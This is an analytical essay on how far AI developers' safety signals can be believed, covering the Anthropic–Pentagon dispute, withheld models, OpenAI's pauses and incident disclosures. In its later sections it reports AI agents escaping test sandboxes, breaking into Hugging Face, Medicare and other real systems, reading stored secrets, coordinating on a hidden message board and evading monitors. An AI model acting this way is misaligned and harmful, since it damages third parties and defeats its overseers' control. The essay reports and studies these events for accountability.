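Most customers click to accept a developer's terms. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was large enough to negotiate, and its dispute with Anthropic has made an unusual amount of private bargaining public.

In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms already allowed some uses of Claude that ordinary customers were denied, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called these terms "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

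That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners. He also said he might use an emergency production law to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

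Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. The government said that no supplier should hold a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and accused the company of exploiting the talks for "public relations". Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling". Anthropic presented its refusal as a safety limit, but both officials treated it as promotion.

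The lawsuit let outsiders compare what Anthropic said in private with what it said in public. In emails to Michael, Amodei had justified the limits by describing how the models behave and fail, which is close to the reason he gave publicly in February. He had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. This consistency suggests he was sincere, though negotiators who expect a public fight may write their emails with that in mind. The government's papers were less consistent. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders can't inspect.

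Hegseth had named the penalty before Anthropic refused, so the company knew roughly what it was risking. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, which was small compared with Anthropic's revenue. The ban on contractors was the greater threat. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A company that wanted only publicity could have gotten it with less financial risk.

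How much the refusal hurt Anthropic overall is harder to establish, because it may have attracted other customers and staff, and Anthropic may have expected Hegseth to back down. The refusal is good evidence that the company cared about these two limits, whatever its reasons. It is weaker evidence of general caution, since Anthropic had agreed to let the military use Claude for hacking.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and struck down one designation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not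 why Anthropic does it". The majority considered it enough that Anthropic shaped each new version of its model through training, even though it could not intervene in a model already in use. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Unless Anthropic wins before the full court or on a further appeal, the second designation stands.

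Anthropic's public warnings have also become a liability in the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court to refuse the rehearing and pointed to the company's own statements about the threats from frontier models. This counts against the view that those warnings are free advertising, even if the brief has no effect on the judges.

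The ruling also makes other suppliers' contracts harder to interpret. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the department. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". He was describing a rival, and outsiders would need the full contract to judge whether he was right. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Under that threat, a company might well accept "all lawful uses" despite serious doubts about its model, so its acceptance would be weak evidence that it considers the model safe for all of them.

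## Actions that cost the company something

Anthropic put business at risk when it refused the Pentagon's terms. AI developers have taken other steps that look expensive, such as withholding a finished model, stopping a training run or reserving computing power for safety work. To judge whether a company that didn't believe its own warnings would have done the same, an observer needs to know what the company gave up, whether it could easily reverse the decision, and whether it had another reason to act. Later events can also show whether the danger was real and whether the company stuck to its decision.

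### Models held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people could use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI gave up hardly any revenue, because it had no product to sell, and it could reverse the decision at any time. It also got a lot of press coverage. By August two recent graduates had built a copy of similar size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so the delay could not have kept the technology scarce for long. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a laboratory that only wanted publicity could have done the same.

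Claude Mythos Preview is a stronger case, mainly because outsiders could check part of what Anthropic said about it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that this unreleased model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

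The company described three examples. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

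Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Willison (2026) supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

Critics objected that much of Anthropic's evidence was vague. It reported "thousands" of flaws rather than an exact count, and its three examples were presumably among the most impressive, so readers can't infer much about a typical find from them. Critics also objected that Anthropic gave no error rates. Suppose volunteers receive 3,000 reports from the model and each takes two hours to check. They would waste 600 hours if 10% were false alarms, and 4,200 if 70% were. Anthropic gave a comparison between the model and its next-best one, Claude Opus 4.6, on a standard test of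 hacking skill, but none for the bug hunt itself, so readers can't tell how many of the flaws an older model would have found in the same code.

The maintainers of the three programs provided the best outside check. Anthropic reported the flaws to them and says all the flaws have since been fixed, which the maintainers could easily refute if it were false. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description, which is a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the text, but changing a single letter would produce a different code. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes its description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the same description in April. This lets a company prove that it knew about a flaw without helping attackers. It doesn't prove that the flaw is serious, and a company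 could withhold the descriptions that turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic gave up less than it might seem. It did not sell the model generally for about nine weeks, until it launched Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, on 9 June (date from the website mythos.one). It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, valued at list price. If running the model costs 40% of list price, the credits would cost Anthropic at most $40 million. Participants could afterwards keep using the model for $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, so the credits were also a free trial. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, which is a more straightforward cost but tiny for a company of its size.

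Withholding a model from customers also doesn't stop the company from using it. In September, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A withheld model can help build its successor, and this kind of help is growing quickly. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 1% of Anthropic's research and development in March 2026 and 26% by August.

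Anthropic could reverse the restriction at any time, and it said from the start that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. It may also have had other reasons to wait, such as too little computing power to serve everyone. The restriction is therefore only modest evidence that the company is cautious, though it is good evidence that the model was strong.

Events have largely supported the warning. Anthropic had predicted that other developers would soon have similar abilities, and four months later OpenAI could not rule out that its own next model had reached a critical level of hacking skill. OpenAI's agents then found previously unknown flaws in the software that was supposed to contain them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and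 could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The critics were still right that readers couldn't judge the size of the danger from what Anthropic published in April, and the error rate missing from that publication can't be worked out from later events.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, after its AI system broke into the start-up Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models on research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, which contains its safety rules. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for its latest models intended for release.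 It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold.

The next pause came a month later. On 20 September a model in training got past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

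OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. The closest figure it gave is an estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats this as a 20% increase in the computing needed for development, which is probably too high. The 20% applies only to the computing used to run monitored models, so if that is half of OpenAI's research computing, the overall increase is 10%. Unlike the cost of a pause, this cost continues after the pause ends. OpenAI said it would not pass it on directly to customers, so the company pays for it, at least initially.

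A pause is easy to reverse, since the company can restart the same run with the same data. OpenAI made one decision in September that would be harder to undo. It said it would never resume training the model that had reached the internet, which meant writing off whatever it had spent on that model. But a model that has learned to get round restrictions may be a poor basis for a product, so OpenAI could have had a commercial reason to abandon it.

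The company had several other reasons to stop. Its research computers had a security problem that it needed to fix regardless of its views on long-term risk. According to the Alignment Forum post *openai has already ended an internal pause*, its own framework required it to halt development of a model with critical hacking ability. Staff were also leaving, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without the August pause. OpenAI announced the September pause hours after admitting that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, so it was already under pressure to act.

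A pause that follows an accident is harder to interpret than one that a company chooses when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose that 10% of cautious developers and 40% of careless ones let a model escape in any given year, and that 90% of the cautious developers and 30% of the careless ones pause after an escape. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a developer is cautious should drop to 20% when she hears of the escape, then rise to 43% when she hears of the pause, which is still below where she started.

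For the same reason, Anthropic's decision not to pause was not necessarily a bad sign. Axios reports that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, or it may have been less willing to stop. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, in Anthropic's case because someone had mistakenly given them internet access.

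A developer that pauses should ideally say in advance what would let it start again. *openai has already ended an internal pause* criticises OpenAI for not doing this. Before the August pause, OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use because it had got round its sandbox, then restored access after testing a new monitoring system. The post objects that nobody outside knew what result the system had to achieve. OpenAI's framework says that development of a critical model must stop until the company has specified safeguards that meet the critical standard, which the post calls circular. The post also reports finding no numerical threshold for resuming work in other developers' frameworks or the research literature. Without such a standard, a company can end a pause as soon as it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders will have no basis for objecting that it ended too early.

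OpenAI was somewhat more specific in September. It said it would wait until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further, and it apparently did both. It set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and then resumed. It announced this on 23 October, three weeks later. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but that does not rule out routes that take more effort. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, and had not verified OpenAI's fixes when The Straits Times reported on them.

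On balance, the pauses are moderate evidence that OpenAI will give up some time for safety, at least after something has gone wrong. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the August pause a positive sign. The September escape came only about a month after OpenAI described its stronger safeguards, so the earlier work clearly hadn't been enough. But a company that paused only for appearances would have had little reason to pause again so soon. OpenAI says in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) that it expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

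### Promises that the company can rewrite

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and switched to matching competitors' safety efforts. The policy still requires extra safeguards, which cost money, as models become more capable.

Anthropic changed the policy openly, which is better than ignoring it. But anyone who treated the 2023 promise as strong evidence of how the company would behave in 2026 trusted it too much. A rough correction is to estimate how often companies rewrite such promises. If a pledge has a 70% chance of surviving each year unchanged, it has a 34% chance of surviving three years. The chance is probably lower for a pledge that is about to become expensive, because the company then has the most reason to rewrite it.

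Anthropic's more recent offers come with conditions. In June 2026, around the time it filed preliminary papers for its share sale, it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as R&D World reported. It did not say it would use the option. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI. He did not call for a halt, but hoped to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of ability.

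Amodei proposed three steps to pace AI development. Developers would first let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

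Attaching conditions to an offer lowers its expected cost. Suppose slowing down would cost a company $20 billion, and it offers to do so if its rivals agree (a 50% chance), the US government helps (20%) and China cooperates (10%). If these are independent, the chance of all three is 1%, and the offer costs the company $200 million on average. A company seeking promotion might pay that to be seen as the responsible one. The real odds got worse within days, when President Trump rejected the idea of new rules and, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's leader called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

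But a sincere company might make the same offer. Public offers can help bring about a slowdown because each developer learns what the others would accept. We learn more from what the company does without waiting for others and how hard it works to get its conditions met. The evaluators are a real concession if they can publish what they find. Anthropic's work on legislation is less clearly a concession. thezvi judged its leaked draft bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law because it would have overridden so much state law.

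Anthropic's release of a new Opus model ten days after the September essay didn't break any promise, because the essay allowed for continued progress and the company had presumably finished most of the work on the model before Amodei published it. Nearly any developer with a finished model would have released it, sincere or not, so the release should not change an observer's opinion much. Anthropic could have given outsiders much better evidence than the essay did by holding the model back for even a month and explaining what it was checking in that time.

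Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong." Outsiders can judge Anthropic by that standard too, if the company tells them when something has looked wrong.

### The argument that stopping alone would not help

Developers answer that a company that stops by itself only lets others take the lead. Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers. He had made a similar argument in a January essay. According to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said flatly in that essay that others would go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz was disappointed because he read this as a commitment to keep racing.

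The argument against pausing is strongest if a less careful rival is close behind and would gain a lasting advantage by getting ahead. It is much weaker against a short delay by a company with a long lead. A developer that is six months ahead can stop for one month and still be five months ahead. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, China is a poor reason to refuse a brief pause, although Anthropic and OpenAI might still worry about each other. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September also suggests that a developer can stop briefly by itself, though stopping for a year would be very different.

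The argument that rivals would catch up is not a reason to refuse smaller measures either. For example, a company could publish the conditions for ending a pause without helping a rival catch up. It could also let evaluators report what they find, as long as they left out trade secrets.

Any developer can use the argument. A sincere company may continue because it believes that a careful leader is safer than a careless one, and a promotional company may continue because it wants the money. A refusal to stop unilaterally is therefore very weak evidence either way. Some executives disagree about whether outside pressure is needed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace themselves safely, whereas Amodei called for regulation.

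### What happened to the White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft, share information about risks and report what their models can and cannot do. There was no penalty for breaking these promises and no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

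In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many of these commitments the companies had kept. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted from the original text, such as "report limitations" or "protect children". They then searched for documents each company had published by the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool. A company got one point for an indicator if its own documents contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

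| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 66.7% |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 36.7% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% |

The average was 53%. (Wang and colleagues' text puts Adobe at 36.7%, but their averages only work if it scored 50%.)

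The companies generally scored best on promises that also helped their business, so those points are weak evidence that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since a company has to describe a product to sell it. OpenAI, the overall leader, did not get the point for reporting limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, and only Google and Inflection had shown that they gave their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

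Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, which doesn't fit its other figures.) Companies have a decent excuse for disclosing little here, because a detailed account of their security could help a thief. That excuse doesn't work for the commitment to reward outsiders who find flaws, where the average was 34.4%, because a reward won't attract many reports if nobody has heard of it.

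The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. With one exception, the companies had promised to act, but had not promised to publish proof. Eight companies gained 13 percentage points without doing anything, because they made no audio or image models and so automatically met all four indicators on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

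The study also doesn't establish whether a company would have done the same without a commitment. The researchers suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they have done about each promise, including what they changed because of it. An audience would learn much more from that than from another signature. The researchers also want commitments to specify what counts as success, which is much the same as what OpenAI's critics wanted for its pauses.

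### How much computing power goes to safety

How a company divides its computing power is some evidence of its priorities, because computing power used for one project is unavailable for others. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing during a single week, 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

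Soni reports that Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. If such work took another 10% of the computing power, dividing it evenly would raise the safety share to 11%. A company trying to look good would have been tempted to count all of it as safety, so the choice makes the figure somewhat more believable. Anthropic still chose the week and decided what belonged in each category.

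News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni and Ghaffary say it is safety's share of some of Anthropic's research, which Soni specifies as the research that AI carries out itself. EconoTimes says AI-driven work used 12% of all research computing. A reader who combined these claims could easily conclude that safety's share had doubled.

Whether 6% is enough depends on what the work achieves, and there is no agreed standard. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its measurements to change if developers coordinated on slowing down. It plans to publish them regularly and let independent evaluators monitor them. A series of figures would be much harder to arrange in advance than one good week, and would show whether safety's share shrinks as the company gets more computers. OpenAI's 20%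 figure for monitoring is not comparable because it is a percentage of the work being monitored, not of all research.

OpenAI's history is a good reason to want regular figures. In July 2023 it publicly promised to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Outsiders learned about the shortfall only through a leak.

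### People who left

Employees can also risk their own money to give a warning. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then changed its policy and he kept the shares. His refusal is just as informative as if he had lost them, because he expected to lose them when he decided.

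Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got far more attention. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Ghaffary. People who leave a company usually give up their salary and any shares they haven't yet earned, but keep the rest. If a researcher owns $6 million in shares and is due another $4 million over the next few years, resigning costs her the $4 million plus her pay, less whatever she earns elsewhere. If she keeps the shares she owns, she has a financial reason not to damage the company, which makes her criticism more credible. But she may also gain an audience, a book contract or a job at an organisation that shares her views.

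A resignation is evidence of what the person believes, and it can count for or against the employer. Coxon's resignation makes it harder to argue that everyone at Anthropic treats the danger as a sales pitch. But he left because he thought the company was not acting responsibly, so Anthropic can't take credit for what he gave up.

Outsiders can learn little from many departures. Axios names four people with senior ethics or safety roles who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, but does not give their reasons. Some may have been worried, and others may have been tired or had a better offer. AI researchers change jobs often, so an observer would need to know whether safety staff were leaving faster than their colleagues. Even then, one person who gives up something to explain what went wrong is probably better evidence than several who leave quietly.

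## Incident reports and checks by outsiders

A developer can't choose when one of its models breaks into somebody else's computers, the way it can choose when to pause a training run. The victim or the police may also hold part of the evidence. Outsiders can then compare the day the company learned of the problem with the day it told the people affected, and its first account with its later ones.

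### Three cases from 2026

In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching a question about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the third case, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises that Anthropic had meant to be simulations.

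| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| Who found it | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | OpenAI, by 12 August | Anthropic, in a review begun on 23 July |
| When the company told those affected | By 21 July | 10 September | By about the end of July |
| Who told the public | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Australia's prime minister on 24 September | Anthropic on 30 July |
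| What the affected party confirmed | Access to some internal data and credentials; no sign of tampering with public models | Access to non-public files; no individual medical records on the portal | No statement in the main news accounts |
| First explanation | Models "hyperfocused" on a test, with reduced safeguards | Models "took actions we did not intend" | A misconfigured test environment |
| Main later correction | Staff had seen warning signs since May | The agent had reached credentials | A fourth incident, and a finding of misaligned behaviour |

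Hugging Face detected its intruder without help from OpenAI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company described what the intruder had reached, advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had told law enforcement. Neither company yet knew whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

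On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its network, and a day later staff linked the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) then announced that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days before the alert.

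### How long each company waited

The time a company takes to notice an incident mostly reflects how well it monitors its models. The time it then takes to tell the people affected is more of a choice, so it is better evidence of candour.

OpenAI took about nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and disclosed the attack a day later. It was much slower to discover and disclose the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The company emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, at least 29 days after documenting the breach.

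OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a fair reason for some delay, since the company had been reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs and presumably had many false leads to rule out. But it only weakly justifies a month's silence, because OpenAI could have told the agency that one of its models might have entered the portal and asked it to check its records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded at a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports.

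The Australian government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI had emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its own systems missed the breach.

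OpenAI's two delays are most informative when compared. In July the victim had already published its account and called in the authorities, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role quiet. In August nobody outside the company knew about the Medicare incident. If almost every company admits its role quickly in the first situation, a prompt admission in July is almost no evidence of candor. If 70% of candid companies and 20% of secretive ones report promptly in the second situation, an observer who starts out 50% confident that a company is candid should become 78% confident after a prompt report and 27% confident after a slow one.

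By that measure Anthropic did better. It published its findings within a week of starting to look, and Digital Trends' *Claude went rogue during a test and broke into three real companies* points out that nobody had complained. But *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, when customers and journalists were likely to ask every developer whether its models had done the same. The earliest incident dated back to April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

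A company can also disclose some incidents and hold back others. On 16 September OpenAI released six reports of misbehaviour by its models, but not the Medicare case, which it had already reported to the agency. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Some delay is sensible, but OpenAI could have said that it was withholding other cases, so that readers wouldn't mistake the six reports for a complete list.

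### What the companies corrected later

On 21 July OpenAI described one of the models involved as "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests an upcoming product. A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the attack. The same day, a technology executive at Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed to reporters that the hack had affected one of the company's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

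The most embarrassing facts came out in August. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff had let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone shared discoveries. Agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

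Even the account of how OpenAI dealt with the message board became less flattering. After company executives spoke at a security conference, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages in early July and shut the operation down. Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had rebuilt the affected software after an outage and cleared the board only as a side effect. The leaders handling the outage hadn't known the board existed. Fortune may have simplified what the executives said, but its version makes OpenAI seem much more in control than the company's later one does.

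The Medicare correction is smaller but clearer. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By the end of the month, the company said the model had accessed some and named three more Australian agencies whose systems its models had entered, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI still found no evidence of access to individual patient records.

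Nearly all of these corrections made the company look worse. That alone doesn't prove concealment, because an honest first account written in a hurry will also grow as investigators find more. It matters more whether the company already knew what it left out. Some people at OpenAI knew about the events of May and June, though those who wrote the July announcement may not have. In the Medicare email, "no evidence" may have been accurate at the time, but the email would have been more useful if OpenAI had said which records it had not yet searched.

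Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), objected that describing an AI agent as acting by itself shifted some of the blame away from OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. OpenAI later accepted more of the responsibility. It reported that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that it had not run its reasoning monitors on the tests in question.

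Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test set-up. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes the company as blaming a "misconfiguration" that neither it nor Irregular, the firm running the exercises, had noticed. ITWeb's *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* quotes it as blaming a "misunderstanding" between the two. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

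Anthropic found its three original incidents in a review of 141,006 runs, or about one incident per 47,000 runs. This rate is less reassuring than it looks, because one incident involved four runs and the total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it encountered a real target. Readers would learn more from how often a model attacked a real target when it encountered one. Anthropic also reported that its newest model stopped after recognising a real system, while an older one carried on. That is encouraging, but there are too few cases to establish a trend.

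### Whether a confession is an advertisement

Parts of OpenAI's July announcement read like promotion. The company called the incident "unprecedented", referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. The announcement ended with a friendly quotation from the chief executive of Hugging Face, which OpenAI had just admitted to its programme for vetted security users.

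Victims of an attack can also have something to promote. Hugging Face credited its own AI with helping to catch the intruder. It also reported that safeguards on commercial models had blocked its analysis of the attack, so it used a freely downloadable model, the kind its own site hosts. Other security teams still learned from the report to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

Disclosure had other drawbacks for OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The company also delayed a new model and paused some of its training. Australia set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. An invitation to security teams would probably not have justified these drawbacks, and OpenAI could have promoted the same skills by publishing a test score.

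The companies also played down their models' skill when that suited them. Kwon called the Australian breaches "not super sophisticated", and Anthropic stressed that Claude had used fairly basic techniques. Such remarks don't promote the models' hacking ability, but they may reassure regulators. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, points to another way the companies could benefit. She argues in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk takes attention away from dangers that exist today. The article includes uncontrolled hacking among the subjects Silicon Valley is more comfortable avoiding.

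I think some sentences in the July announcement can fairly be called advertising, but advertising is a poor explanation of why OpenAI published it. The later technical report is much harder to read as a sales pitch. Most agents that joined the attack already had the answers to their test, and they gained nothing by trying to fool a check that OpenAI's scoring system didn't make.

The August account still has gaps. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's report, though shorter, contained more technical evidence. She also found the agents' messages missing from OpenAI's technical report, but the company printed many of them in the summary it published the same day. OpenAI wrote there that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its researchers had improved that monitoring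 with the benefit of hindsight, so catching this attack is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one.

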